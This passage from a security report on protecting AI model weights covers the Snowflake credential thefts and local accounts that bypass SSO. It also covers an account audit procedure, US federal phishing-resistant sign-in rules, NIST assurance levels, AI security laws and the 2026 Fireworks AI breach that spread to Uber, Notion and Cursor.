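Allow lists fail in several ways. An administrator may add a cloud provider's whole address range to stop complaints, which lets in anyone who rents a server from that provider. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop can send requests through the gateway. The list also has to cover every route, including the command-line program and the API. At BeyondTrust, Okta's API accepted a stolen session that the administration console had refused.

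### How infostealers collect passwords

Six families of infostealer, including Redline, Vidar and Lumma, supplied the passwords for the Snowflake campaign. An infection typically goes like this:

1. Someone downloads a program from an untrustworthy site, for instance a pirated game, and runs it. The malware is inside.
2. The malware reads the browser's saved passwords. The browser encrypts them, but it must be able to decrypt them whenever the user visits a site, and malware running under the same user's account can usually do so too. It also copies session tokens.
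3. It sends everything to the operator as one bundle, known as a log. This may take less than a minute, and some infostealers then delete themselves.
4. The operator sells the log or trades it with others. Buyers can search thousands of logs for a particular service.

The malware's log lists each saved password with the web address where the user entered it. If a service gives each customer a separate address, as Snowflake does, a buyer of the log can see whose database the password opens. The person who ran the malware may have been stealing indiscriminately, looking for game accounts or bank details. Years later, a more ambitious criminal can search the same logs for companies worth extorting.

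Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors and were also used for gaming and pirated software, according to Mandiant findings quoted in The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims*. Clients usually have no security software on such computers and cannot inspect them. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* reports that contractors often use one personal computer for several clients and have administrator rights in those clients' systems. One infection can therefore expose several companies' databases.

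A company can have the same problem with its own staff if browsers copy passwords between work and home computers. The password attackers used to get into Okta's support system had been saved in an employee's personal Google account. Companies can turn off password saving in browsers on managed devices and give contractors managed laptops. A laptop costs a few hundred dollars, a small expense for a contractor who can read sensitive data.

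### How a password survives single sign-on

After a company connects an application to its identity provider, users can often still sign in through accounts whose usernames and passwords the application checks itself, until an administrator removes that option. These are called local accounts because the application stores them.

Suppose a company with 400 employees keeps research data on a cloud platform.

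1. In 2021, before the company has SSO, an administrator creates a local account for an outside analyst. The account has a password and permission to read all the research data.
2. The analyst saves the password in the browser on a home computer. An infostealer copies it a few months later.
3. In 2023 the company connects the platform to its identity provider and gives every employee two security keys. The platform's sign-in page gets a new button for SSO. The old boxes for username and password stay underneath.
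4. The analyst's contract ends. The IT department checks the identity provider, finds no account in the analyst's name and considers the matter closed.
5. In 2024 a criminal buys the log, opens the sign-in page, ignores the SSO button and types in the old password. The platform compares it with the stored record, finds that it matches and issues a session token. The criminal can now read everything the analyst could read.

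This sign-in does not use the 800 security keys. The identity provider never receives a request, so it cannot log the intruder or raise an alert. It also cannot enforce the managed-device rule that protected ReliaQuest. Only the platform records the sign-in, and the company may not be collecting the platform's logs.

Employee accounts can have the same problem. An employee's user record on the platform may contain both a link to the identity provider and an old password. If the company disables only her SSO account when she leaves, the password still works.

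Companies also keep some local accounts on purpose. Administrators need another way in if the identity provider fails. Older scripts may still sign in with passwords, and outside partners may not be in the company's directory. Some services charge more for SSO, so a small team may put off adopting it. Each reason may be sensible, but after a few years a company can lose track of how many local accounts it has.

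### Who was responsible

Cloud companies usually describe security as a shared responsibility, in which the provider protects its buildings, machines and software, and the customer decides who has an account and how that person signs in. Under this division, the Snowflake thefts were the customers' failure. Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had breached Snowflake's own systems, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* also blames weak management of identities and access. Only the customers knew which contractors had left and which network addresses their staff used. The affected customers could also have turned on MFA, as others had.

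The case against Snowflake is that, before the campaign, MFA was optional and users had to enrol themselves. Optional protections leave some customers exposed, and criminals who buy passwords in bulk can try every account until one opens. Snowflake also had the records of all its customers, so it could have noticed the same unfamiliar program and addresses at many of them, whereas a single customer saw only one odd sign-in.

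Snowflake made the same mistake on a smaller scale. In June 2024 it acknowledged that the attackers had also entered a former employee's demonstration account, which was outside the company's SSO and had no MFA. Snowflake said the account contained no sensitive data.

A provider that requires MFA breaks customers' scripts and gets complaints, while most of the harm from a breach falls on other people. The Justice Department's $9.5 million figure does not include the losses of the 100 million people whose records the group took, and these people could not choose any of the settings. The provider is therefore the better party to set a minimum, because it can do so once for everyone. The customer remains responsible for whatever depends on local knowledge, such as old accounts and allow lists. Blaming only the provider would be a mistake for an AI developer, because proving the provider at fault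 would not recover stolen weights.

### What Snowflake changed

iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reported in June 2024 that Snowflake planned to make customers adopt stronger controls, such as MFA or network policies, its name for allow lists. The change took more than two years.

| Date | Rule for signing in with a password | Accounts covered |
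|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2024 | MFA optional | All |
| July 2024 | Administrators can require MFA for all their users | Customers who choose it |
| October 2024 | MFA on by default | Human users in newly created customer accounts |
| August to October 2026 | No sign-in with a password alone | All remaining human and service users, one customer account at a time |

The Hacker News took the last row from Snowflake's documentation on 6 August 2026. Krebs on Security wrote in September that Snowflake had made MFA mandatory on all accounts, but this probably simplifies a change that was still under way. If Snowflake kept to its schedule, the change was complete by the end of October. Trial accounts and reader accounts are exempt. Trial accounts matter little unless someone loads real data into them. Reader accounts, which let a customer share data with an organization that is not a Snowflake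 customer, may contain the data that the customer wants to protect.

The slow pace is understandable. A person can enrol a phone in a few minutes, but a program that signs in with a password needs new code and a different credential, and some customers have hundreds of these programs. Still, Snowflake introduced secure defaults for new accounts only about four months after Mandiant's report, which suggests that such defaults take little effort if a provider sets them before customers build anything.

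The new rule does not make sign-in phishing-resistant, and criminals now also attack SSO itself. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes telephone attacks like the one on ReliaQuest. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that 83% of the compromises it covered for the second half of 2025 stemmed from compromised identities. If a company moves its local accounts into an SSO system with weak sign-in factors, criminals may simply attack that system instead.

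### Local accounts around model weights

The Snowflake group stole personal and financial records, but its method would work on any system that accepts a password from the internet. The Justice Department says that the conspirators downloaded terabytes of information, which is also the scale of a large model's weights. This shows that criminals with bought passwords can handle such volumes, but the downloads came from many victims over several months, so a single transfer of that size might still be noticed.

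AI developers store and use weights in several kinds of systems that may have local accounts. The entries below describe common arrangements, not findings about a particular laboratory.

| System | What an intruder may find | Typical account outside SSO |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket, a cloud folder for large files | Checkpoints and finished models | The cloud account's original owner login; user accounts from before SSO |
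| Notebook server, where researchers run code in a browser | Code, and any file the server can read | A password or token that a researcher set for that server |
| Experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of training runs | The location of checkpoints, and sometimes the checkpoints | Accounts for outside collaborators |
| Model registry, a catalog of finished models | Models ready for use | The administrator account from installation; accounts for old scripts |

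The notebook server is easy to overlook because it may not store any weights. Anyone who signs in to it can run code with the server's permissions. If the server can read the storage bucket, so can an intruder who signs in, and the bucket's log will contain only the server's name. A researcher may have started the server for one afternoon's work and protected it with a short password.

Developers can avoid some of this work by choosing services carefully. Before putting checkpoints on a new service, a developer can ask whether new users get a password by default, whether an administrator can turn off password sign-in completely, and whether the service exports its sign-in logs. A service should not hold weights if administrators cannot turn off password sign-in completely.

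### Finding the accounts

An audit that starts from the identity provider will miss local accounts, because the identity provider lists only the applications connected to it. A better audit starts from the weights and traces which systems and accounts can reach them.

1. List every place that stores a copy of the weights, and every system that can read those places. The storage logs and permission settings contain most of the names. Network scans for sign-in pages and a search through invoices may turn up services that a team bought by itself.

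2. Export the full list of users from each system. Snowflake has a built-in table for this, which Mandiant recommends to investigators. It gives each user's role, email address, creation date, last password change and MFA status. Other systems may need a script or a patient administrator.

3. Compare the list with the staff directory. Every account needs a living owner who still works there or a program that still runs. Accounts with a password, no MFA and a last password change several years ago come first.

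4. Search the sign-in logs for password use. Datadog Security Labs published a query that lists successful Snowflake sign-ins whose first factor was a password. A more general check is to compare two logs:

   local sign-ins = sign-ins in the application's log − sign-ins the identity provider approved for that application

The result should be empty except for approved emergency use. This step cannot replace the user list, because the Snowflake records that Mandiant used go back only one year. An account unused for three years will not appear in them, though its password may still work.

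5. Remove the passwords. Hiding the password boxes on the sign-in page is not enough if the command-line program or the API still accepts them. The administrator should delete the stored password, set the system to accept only SSO, and end open sessions. Programs need a different kind of credential, preferably one that expires quickly.

6. Test the result. A tester creates a local account with a password and tries to sign in from an unmanaged computer on an outside network, by every route the system offers. If any attempt works, the setting does not do what the administrator thought.

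7. Keep one or two emergency accounts for the day the identity provider fails. Each should have a long random password in a safe, a security key registered directly with the system, and an allow list. Any use should alert the security team at once. Staff should practise with these accounts, since an emergency account that nobody has tried may not work.

The audit goes out of date as soon as someone creates another local account, so the developer should run steps 2 to 4 automatically, perhaps every week, and set an alert for new password users. It can also pay someone to search infostealer logs for its own web addresses, including those of contractors' accounts.

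Some local accounts will remain, and for these the developer can watch for unusual reading. Mandiant saw a clear spike in the number of tables that compromised accounts opened, because an intruder has to explore while a normal user returns to the same few. It advised dividing each day's count by the account's own average, since a busy program would otherwise hide the intruder:

rate = (today's count ÷ average daily count) × 100

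An account that opens four storage folders on an average day and 120 today has a rate of 3,000 percent. A program that opens 5,000 every day stays near 100 percent. A thief who knows where the weights are can open only that folder and keep the rate low, so the alert works best against criminals who have bought a password and do not know what it gives access to.

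## The US federal requirement for phishing-resistant sign-in

In January 2022 the US government required its agencies to use phishing-resistant sign-in for staff and contractors, and to stop accepting codes and push approvals from them. The rule is stricter than that of Snowflake, which took more than two years to make a second factor compulsory and still accepts some factors that a fake page can relay. The federal rule does not apply to AI developers' own systems, but it is a large trial of compulsory phishing-resistant sign-in in organizations with old software, unusual workplaces and many outside workers. The laws that do apply to AI developers are much less specific.

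### From any second factor to a phishing-resistant one

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, on 12 May 2021. It gave agencies 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication (MFA) and encrypt their data. The heads of civilian agencies had to report progress every 60 days until they finished, and those who missed the deadline had to explain why in writing. The order's passage on MFA did not distinguish between second factors, so agencies could comply by using text-message codes.

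The stricter rule is in memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (2022), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their systems. Under "zero trust", being inside an organization's network gives a user no extra access, and every application checks the user's identity.

M-22-09 covers agency staff, contractors and partners. Partners are outside users whose work with an agency's systems calls for strong sign-in, such as a company that submits financial information. Each agency decides who counts as a partner. For all three groups, agencies must end support for codes sent by text message or voice call, other one-time codes, and push notifications. The memorandum accepts either the government's Personal Identity Verification (PIV) smart cards or authenticators based on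 FIDO2 and WebAuthn as replacements.

Members of the public don't have to use phishing-resistant sign-in, because some lack up-to-date devices. But an agency's public website that offers MFA must let them choose a phishing-resistant method, which in practice means supporting security keys or passkeys. Agencies should not ask users for the make or model of their key.

| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
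|---|---|
| 8 November 2021 | Adopt MFA of any kind (Executive Order 14028) |
| 25 February 2022 | Name a person to lead the zero trust work |
| 27 March 2022 | Submit a plan and a budget estimate |
| 26 January 2023 | Offer the public a phishing-resistant option; drop rules that force users to change passwords regularly or include special characters |
| 30 September 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024 | Meet the memorandum's other security goals, including phishing-resistant sign-in for staff, contractors and partners |

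OMB told agencies to pay for the first two years from their existing budgets or from other sources, such as a federal technology fund.

Several other provisions address weaknesses that attackers have used elsewhere. Agencies must run central identity systems, partly so they can promptly disable the accounts of people who leave. They must consider at least one fact about the user's device when they grant access, a milder form of the managed-device rule that protected ReliaQuest. To address the kind of help-desk calls reported at MGM, account recovery must be rare and difficult for an attacker to get through, with checks such as an in-person visit or a live video call.

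Two provisions seem to conflict with the lessons of the Snowflake thefts. The first bans mandatory regular password changes, although a forced change would have made most of the stolen Snowflake passwords useless. OMB's reason is that people who must keep changing their passwords choose weaker ones. This reasoning is sound if a password alone never opens an account, but the Snowflake accounts had no second factor.

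The other concerns networks. OMB expects agencies to stop requiring users to reach applications through particular networks, but a network allow list would have blocked most of the Snowflake sign-ins. OMB is concerned that an application may trust anyone already on the right network. An application can avoid this by using an allow list to refuse connections from other networks while still requiring full proof of identity from everyone else. This combination suits a model-weight storage system with few legitimate users better than it suits an agency's email.

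### Later orders

The Trump administration has withdrawn or replaced several related rules. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum that ended the requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OMB also replaced a 2021 memorandum on security logs in May 2026.

M-22-09 appears to still be in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda from January 2025 to June 2026 contains no title that withdraws it, though a memorandum can change an earlier one without mentioning it in the title. More directly, the technical guidelines the government issued in July 2025 repeat the requirement for federal staff, contractors and partners. A year later, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the FIDO standards, still treated M-22-09 as current policy in comments to the government.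 Its members sell products that meet the rule, which gives it an interest in that reading but also a reason to notice a repeal.

The main change since then is to how the public signs in. OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) makes Login.gov, a service run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the common sign-in for federal services. Agencies have two years to offer it on a wide range of public websites and may keep commercial providers alongside it, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026). GSA expects this to reduce the number of separate usernames and passwords.

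### The technical definition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's guidelines for sign-in, defines phishing resistance as the ability of a sign-in protocol to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. The definition applies whether an email, a search result or something else led the person to the fake site. A method in which the user types in a code cannot qualify.

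NIST recognizes two ways to achieve phishing resistance. Verifier name binding ties the authenticator's response to the site's address. WebAuthn works this way, which is why the attackers got nothing usable from the security keys at Cloudflare. Channel binding, which PIV cards use, ties the response to one encrypted connection.

1. The employee's browser opens an encrypted connection to the site. The two sides exchange messages that contain fresh random values, so the messages differ on every connection.
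2. The site asks for a certificate, a statement in which a trusted authority links a public key to a person.
3. The employee unlocks the card with a PIN, and the card signs a hash of the messages exchanged so far.
4. The site checks the signature against its own record of those messages. It also checks that the certificate is genuine and that the issuer has not revoked it.

In symbols, the card computes

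signature = Sign(card's private key, hash(messages on this connection))

In a relay attack, the victim connects to a fake site, which opens its own connection to the real one. The card signs the messages from the first connection, but the real site checks the signature against the messages from the second. Because the messages differ, the check fails and so does the sign-in.

NIST considers channel binding more secure because it works even against an attacker who has a forged certificate for the genuine address. Such an attacker can defeat WebAuthn. The two methods give much the same protection against the criminals who attacked Twilio and Uber, and NIST accepts both.

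### Three assurance levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) grade sign-in by how confident a site can be that the user controls the account's credentials. The grades are called authentication assurance levels (AALs).

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | One factor, such as a password | Two factors | Two factors, one of them a private key that cannot leave its hardware |
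| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Optional | Sites must offer it; federal staff, contractors and partners must use it | Compulsory for everyone |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Longest session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity (both recommended) | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes without activity (recommended) |

A company can reach AAL2 with passwords and app codes if it also offers a phishing-resistant option, so users of an AAL2 product may still be vulnerable to relay attacks. AAL3 protects users against these attacks and is more suitable for people who can read stored weights. AAL3's session limits match the defaults Okta introduced for administrators after its 2023 breach.

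Synced passkeys cannot reach AAL3 because syncing copies the private key off the device. NIST first addressed them in an April 2024 supplement, which it withdrew in August 2025 when the new edition of the guidelines replaced it (NIST, 2024). NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to that edition, lists the weak points of the cloud account and its recovery process, as well as the risk that users share a key with someone else. Agencies can reduce the risk of sharing by using device management to keep the keys on approved devices.

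A site can also tell the two kinds of passkey apart, because WebAuthn responses include a marker, called Backup Eligible, that shows whether a passkey can sync. An AI developer could refuse passkeys that can sync at the system that stores its weights and still accept them for less sensitive applications.

NIST says the levels protect against stolen credentials but not against users who willingly hand theirs over, so an engineer who decides to help a thief can pass an AAL3 check.

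### Smart cards and FIDO2 keys

PIV cards are older than the FIDO standards, and OMB still requires agencies to use them as the primary way into federal systems. Their one clear administrative advantage is that the authority that issues a card can revoke its certificate centrally, and every system that checks the revocation list will then refuse the card. FIDO2 has no such list, because each site holds its own public key for the user. NIST advises putting applications behind single sign-on, so that an administrator has only a few keys to remove after an incident.

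FIDO2 keys are easier to issue than PIV cards and work with more devices and applications. Issuing a PIV card requires a government process that can take months, and the FIDO Alliance notes that the cards do not work easily with mobile devices or some modern applications. A FIDO2 key needs only an identity provider and a browser that support it. Private companies that don't already run their own certificate authority therefore usually choose FIDO2 keys.

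Agencies have begun to treat certificates and FIDO2 as complementary. In February 2026 the Defense Department kept certificates as its primary method but approved FIDO2 passkeys where certificates are not feasible, according to Federal News Network's *DoD memo's use cases clarify mission impact of new policies on PKI* (2026). In addition to federal smart cards, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) now accepts hardware tokens that carry federal certificates. Under CMS's *CISO Memo 26-05* (2026), users who have neither are to sign in with FIDO2, passkeys or WebAuthn.

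### What the Agriculture Department did

The best-documented project under the federal policy is at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which has more than 130,000 employees. The department could not rely on PIV cards alone. Seasonal workers were not eligible for them, and eligible new employees could wait months for one. The cards also could not survive the decontamination that biocontainment laboratories require when someone leaves.

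For years the department gave people without cards a waiver to sign in with a username and password. As phishing improved, the department came to see this as an unacceptable risk, according to *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story* by CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The department had started its own effort before OMB issued M-22-09.

1. It reviewed its password waivers to find out who could not use a card and why.
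2. It chose four services that covered most of what employees do: signing in to Windows, Microsoft's office software, the virtual private network (VPN), and single sign-on.
3. It tested two kinds of credential that stay on one device. One was Windows Hello for Business, which keeps the private key in a computer's security chip. The other was a separate security key, which laboratory workers could take through decontamination.
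4. It connected its single sign-on service to Microsoft's identity provider, which already supported FIDO2. More than 600 internal applications then accepted the new credentials without separate changes to each one.
5. It made the personnel database the authority on who works there, so that software could issue credentials to new employees and remove them when people left.

About 40,000 users had registered by 20 November 2024, when CISA's *USDA Releases Success Story Detailing the Implementation of Phishing-Resistant Multifactor Authentication* (2024) announced the report. Most of the gain came from single sign-on, which the USDA had built earlier for other reasons. An organization with 600 separate sign-in pages would have had to upgrade each one.

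The report is persuasive evidence that phishing-resistant sign-in is feasible. If seasonal workers and staff in sealed laboratories can use security keys, an AI developer would find it hard to argue that its engineers cannot. The report is much weaker evidence about security, because it doesn't count account takeovers before or after the change. It also omits the number of password waivers that remained. CISA was already urging organizations to adopt FIDO when it published the report, and it chose to write about a successful case.

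### Progress elsewhere

The Interior Department's inspector general reported in January 2023, 14 months after the executive order's 180-day deadline, that the department had not consistently applied MFA to 89% of its most valuable systems. Auditors had also cracked the passwords of about one in five active accounts. The department's chief information officer had already told its bureaus to finish moving to phishing-resistant sign-in by the end of fiscal year 2024 (Department of the Interior's *Implementation of Multi-Factor Authentication using Phishing-Resistant Credentials Directive*, 2022).

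The work was not complete everywhere by that deadline. In May 2024, less than five months earlier, OMB was still looking for phishing-resistant methods for some applications, industrial equipment and connected devices, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *OMB explores addressing MFA needs for applications, operational technology in federal agencies* (2024). The Medicare agency published its new sign-in requirements in July 2026, 21 months after the deadline. The agency may only have been tightening an existing rule, but its announcement described the memo as a response to what federal guidance had "long called for".

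OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) is aimed at civilian agencies, so the military's requirements are set separately. The FIDO Alliance reported in July 2026 that the Senate had included a provision in the annual defense bill that would require the Defense Department to use only phishing-resistant sign-in, out of concern that the department was falling behind civilian agencies.

These accounts describe plans, rules and one successful project. They do not include the share of federal users who now sign in with a phishing-resistant method, or the share of systems that have stopped accepting codes. The second figure would be more informative, because an attacker can use any method a system still accepts. On this evidence, the order moved agencies towards better sign-in, but more slowly than OMB planned, and it did not make phishing-resistant sign-in universal by the deadline.

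The clearest gap is in contractors' own systems. M-22-09 covers contractors when they sign in to federal systems, but on their own systems, many that hold sensitive but unclassified government information follow a different NIST document, SP 800-171. The FIDO Alliance points out that the current version of SP 800-171 requires MFA but does not mention phishing resistance. Instead, it requires "replay-resistant" sign-in, which means that an attacker cannot record a response and reuse it later. App codes qualify because each works only once, but the 2022 attackers relayed such codes before they expired. The alliance wants federal contracts to require phishing-resistant sign-in directly. It cites the 2015 breach of the government's personnel office, which it attributes to a compromised authenticator at a contractor.

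The rule also does not protect other credentials. The FIDO Alliance mentions a CISA contractor whose public code repository contained unencrypted credentials for dozens of the agency's internal systems.

### What binds AI developers

An AI company's engineer who signs in to a federal system as a contractor must use a phishing-resistant method, but can sign in to the company's own cloud console with any method the company allows. SP 800-171 may apply if the company holds sensitive government information, but the company's own model weights would not normally count as such information.

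Three sets of rules in Europe and the United States do concern developers' weights. None of them names phishing-resistant sign-in.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signatories must decide which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The code lists MFA as one example of how to keep intruders out of the company's network, and as the means of enforcing the list of people and programs that may access unreleased weights. Signatories must audit that access at least every six months.

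A developer could therefore meet the code's wording with app codes. Doing so would arguably still breach the code, because security has to meet the goal the developer has set and app codes are a poor defense against criminal groups. A regulator would have to make that argument case by case, whereas an OMB official only needs to ask whether a system still accepts sign-in codes. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, which would let a developer use something better than the code describes but makes compliance harder to judge from outside.

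California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models above a computing threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer. The law does not list specific practices or mention MFA, but developers face civil penalties if they do not follow their published frameworks. This makes a specific promise, such as security keys for everyone with access to weights, enforceable, but a promise of "industry-standard access controls" commits a company to very little. Developers may also remove details from the published version to protect their security, so outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of promise a company has made.

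SB 53 also does little to expose thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorized access to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so quietly copying a model would not trigger that duty. The European code is stricter and asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed called for reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. The state then amended the law to follow California's approach more closely, with published frameworks that cover the security of unreleased weights. Neither version specifies how employees should sign in.

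Lawmakers have reason to write in general terms because a named technology can become obsolete, as text-message codes did, and laws are slow to change. They could avoid this problem by following M-22-09, which defines phishing resistance by what a method must achieve. The memo gives PIV and WebAuthn as current examples and names the methods that agencies must drop, including push approval. A future method that meets the definition would comply without an amendment.

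Whether a similar rule would improve security at the largest AI developers depends on how many of their systems still accept weaker sign-in methods, which no law requires them to disclose. Some may already exceed OMB's requirements. The rule would probably matter more for smaller developers and for the contractors and cloud suppliers who can reach the weights, since they have less to lose from a theft. Adoption would be cheap, because a company with a modern identity provider can do most of what the Agriculture Department did by changing settings and buying two keys for each person.

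## Fireworks AI: stolen machine credentials and short-lived ones

In October 2026 intruders twice reached the systems of Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers. They copied customer data, including some unfinished model weights. Attackers also used credentials that Fireworks held to enter storage belonging to Uber and to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A rule like M-22-09 covers people who sign in, so it would not have protected these credentials, which let a supplier's programs read a customer's data. Programs can instead use credentials that expire within hours, which they get by proving their identity to an issuing service.

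### The two intrusions

On 6 October Fireworks noticed that somebody was misusing its internal credentials, and it published a first bulletin three days later. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the intruder had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often put passwords and keys for other services there. At that point Fireworks had found no sign of access to models, training data or queries.

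The second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program there that exposed more customer data (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

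Fireworks updated its bulletin on 9 November, after an investigation by Unit 42. It linked the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group but did not identify the attackers in the second. The updated bulletin lists three kinds of data:

- descriptions of customers' resources, such as their names and creation times
- billing information, such as addresses, invoices and account balances, but no card numbers
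- for a limited number of customers, secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) and "incomplete model weights and datasets", as ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes it

None of the published accounts explains how the attackers got the first credentials. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* attributes them to an employee, but other reports mention only "internal" credentials, which could equally have belonged to a program. The attackers may have used phishing, an infostealer, a leaked configuration file or a flaw in Fireworks' software.

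### Whose weights they were

The weights belonged to Fireworks' customers. The company mainly serves open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the valuable part of a customer's model is the extra training on the customer's own data. The "incomplete" weights are probably checkpoints from unfinished training. Some reports omitted "incomplete" and listed "model weights" among the stolen data, which makes the loss sound larger than it does in the bulletin.

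The bulletin does not name the affected customers or give the size of the files. Uber, Cursor and Notion, which makes workplace software, have described their losses, and the published accounts do not list weights among them. Bloomberg reports that incomplete models were stolen in the first intrusion. For the second, Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data", which might include weights.

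Fireworks described the attack as LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI models and sell it while the victim pays the bill. In *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Help Net Security reported that Google and Mandiant had seen fraudulent charges of up to $1 million at a single organization. The thieves may not have been looking for weights, but the case shows that ordinary criminals can use a stolen credential to reach someone else's checkpoints, which earlier cases only suggested.

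Hosting companies are attractive targets because they store models for many customers. In 2024, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of the software containers that separated customers, and reached other customers' private models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). An AI developer that lets another company run its models therefore depends on how well that company protects its credentials and separates its customers.

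### What the intruders reached at Uber, Notion and Cursor

On 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse, attackers used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driver's licenses from a cloud storage area that Uber had built specifically for Fireworks' work. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. The breach affected 150,000 drivers (Arghire, 2026, *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*). Uber's alerts were on but did not fire, because the attackers presented valid credentials and used data flows that the compromise at Fireworks had opened. The credentials did not work on any of Uber's other systems.

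Notion used Fireworks to classify customers' conversations with its AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Notion heard of the intrusion on 2 November, when staff believed it had affected only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning. It did not have a confirmed list of the stolen data until 8 November. The data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces, and those transcripts contained any passwords or keys that users had typed into the chats.

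The attackers went much further at Cursor, which had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and other accounts of Cursor's 13 November report describe the following sequence.

1. The attackers took the key from Fireworks and copied the contents of the bucket. The key allowed only reading.
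2. The bucket held records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Some contained working credentials that nobody had removed.
3. The attackers used these credentials to enter online tools that Cursor's staff used. They found archived code, support messages and more credentials.
4. Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew the attackers had seen. But the attackers already had another one that could publish software in Cursor's extension marketplace (TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*).
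5. On 29 October they replaced a popular extension there, Anthropic's Claude Code, with a tampered copy. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's statement that the copy was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time.

Up to 5,000 users received the tampered extension, which tried to give the attackers lasting access to their computers. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

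Uber and Cursor had both followed the principle of least privilege, since each credential opened only one storage area. That limited the damage at Uber but not at Cursor, where the storage area contained credentials for other systems. A developer therefore has to search training data for keys and passwords before sharing it with a supplier, and it has to search its own logs too. Checkpoints do not normally contain passwords, but the scripts and settings saved beside them often do.

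### Why a program cannot use a security key

When an unattended training job saves a checkpoint, nobody is there to touch a security key, and a key that signed without a touch would also sign requests from any malware on the same machine. The key's origin check would not help much either, because it protects against lookalike pages, and a program connects to the address in its settings.

Attackers usually steal machine credentials by copying them. Most are bearer credentials, meaning the receiving system accepts them from anyone who presents them. A typical one is an access key, a string that a program reads from its settings and that works until somebody revokes it.

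That can take a long time. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left in a public code repository. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Its holder could send questions to at least 60 private models but could not download them, so the leak did not expose the weights, though a similar key for the storage system would have.

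The problem is larger at platforms that keep keys for many customers. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI programmers that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. It found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame a single group, but the attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables. In May, Braintrust, a company that monitors AI applications, had to ask its customers to replace their keys after an intruder entered one of its cloud accounts (Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). Fireworks warned that deleting a key from a platform does not cancel it, so the customer has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

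Storing the key in an encrypted vault helps, but the program then needs a credential to open the vault. The system that started the program can solve this problem because it already has a record of which machine the program is on and who requested it. It can confirm the program's identity in a signed statement, much as an identity provider does for an employee, so the program's settings don't need to contain a long-lived secret.

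### SSH certificates for engineers

Engineers usually reach the machines of a training cluster through SSH, a standard for encrypted remote login. Traditionally, each engineer has a key pair. She keeps the private key on her laptop, and each server lists the public keys it accepts in a file called `authorized_keys`. The entries normally have no expiry date. A cluster of 2,000 machines with 300 engineers could have up to 600,000 entries, and somebody has to delete the right 2,000 when an engineer leaves.

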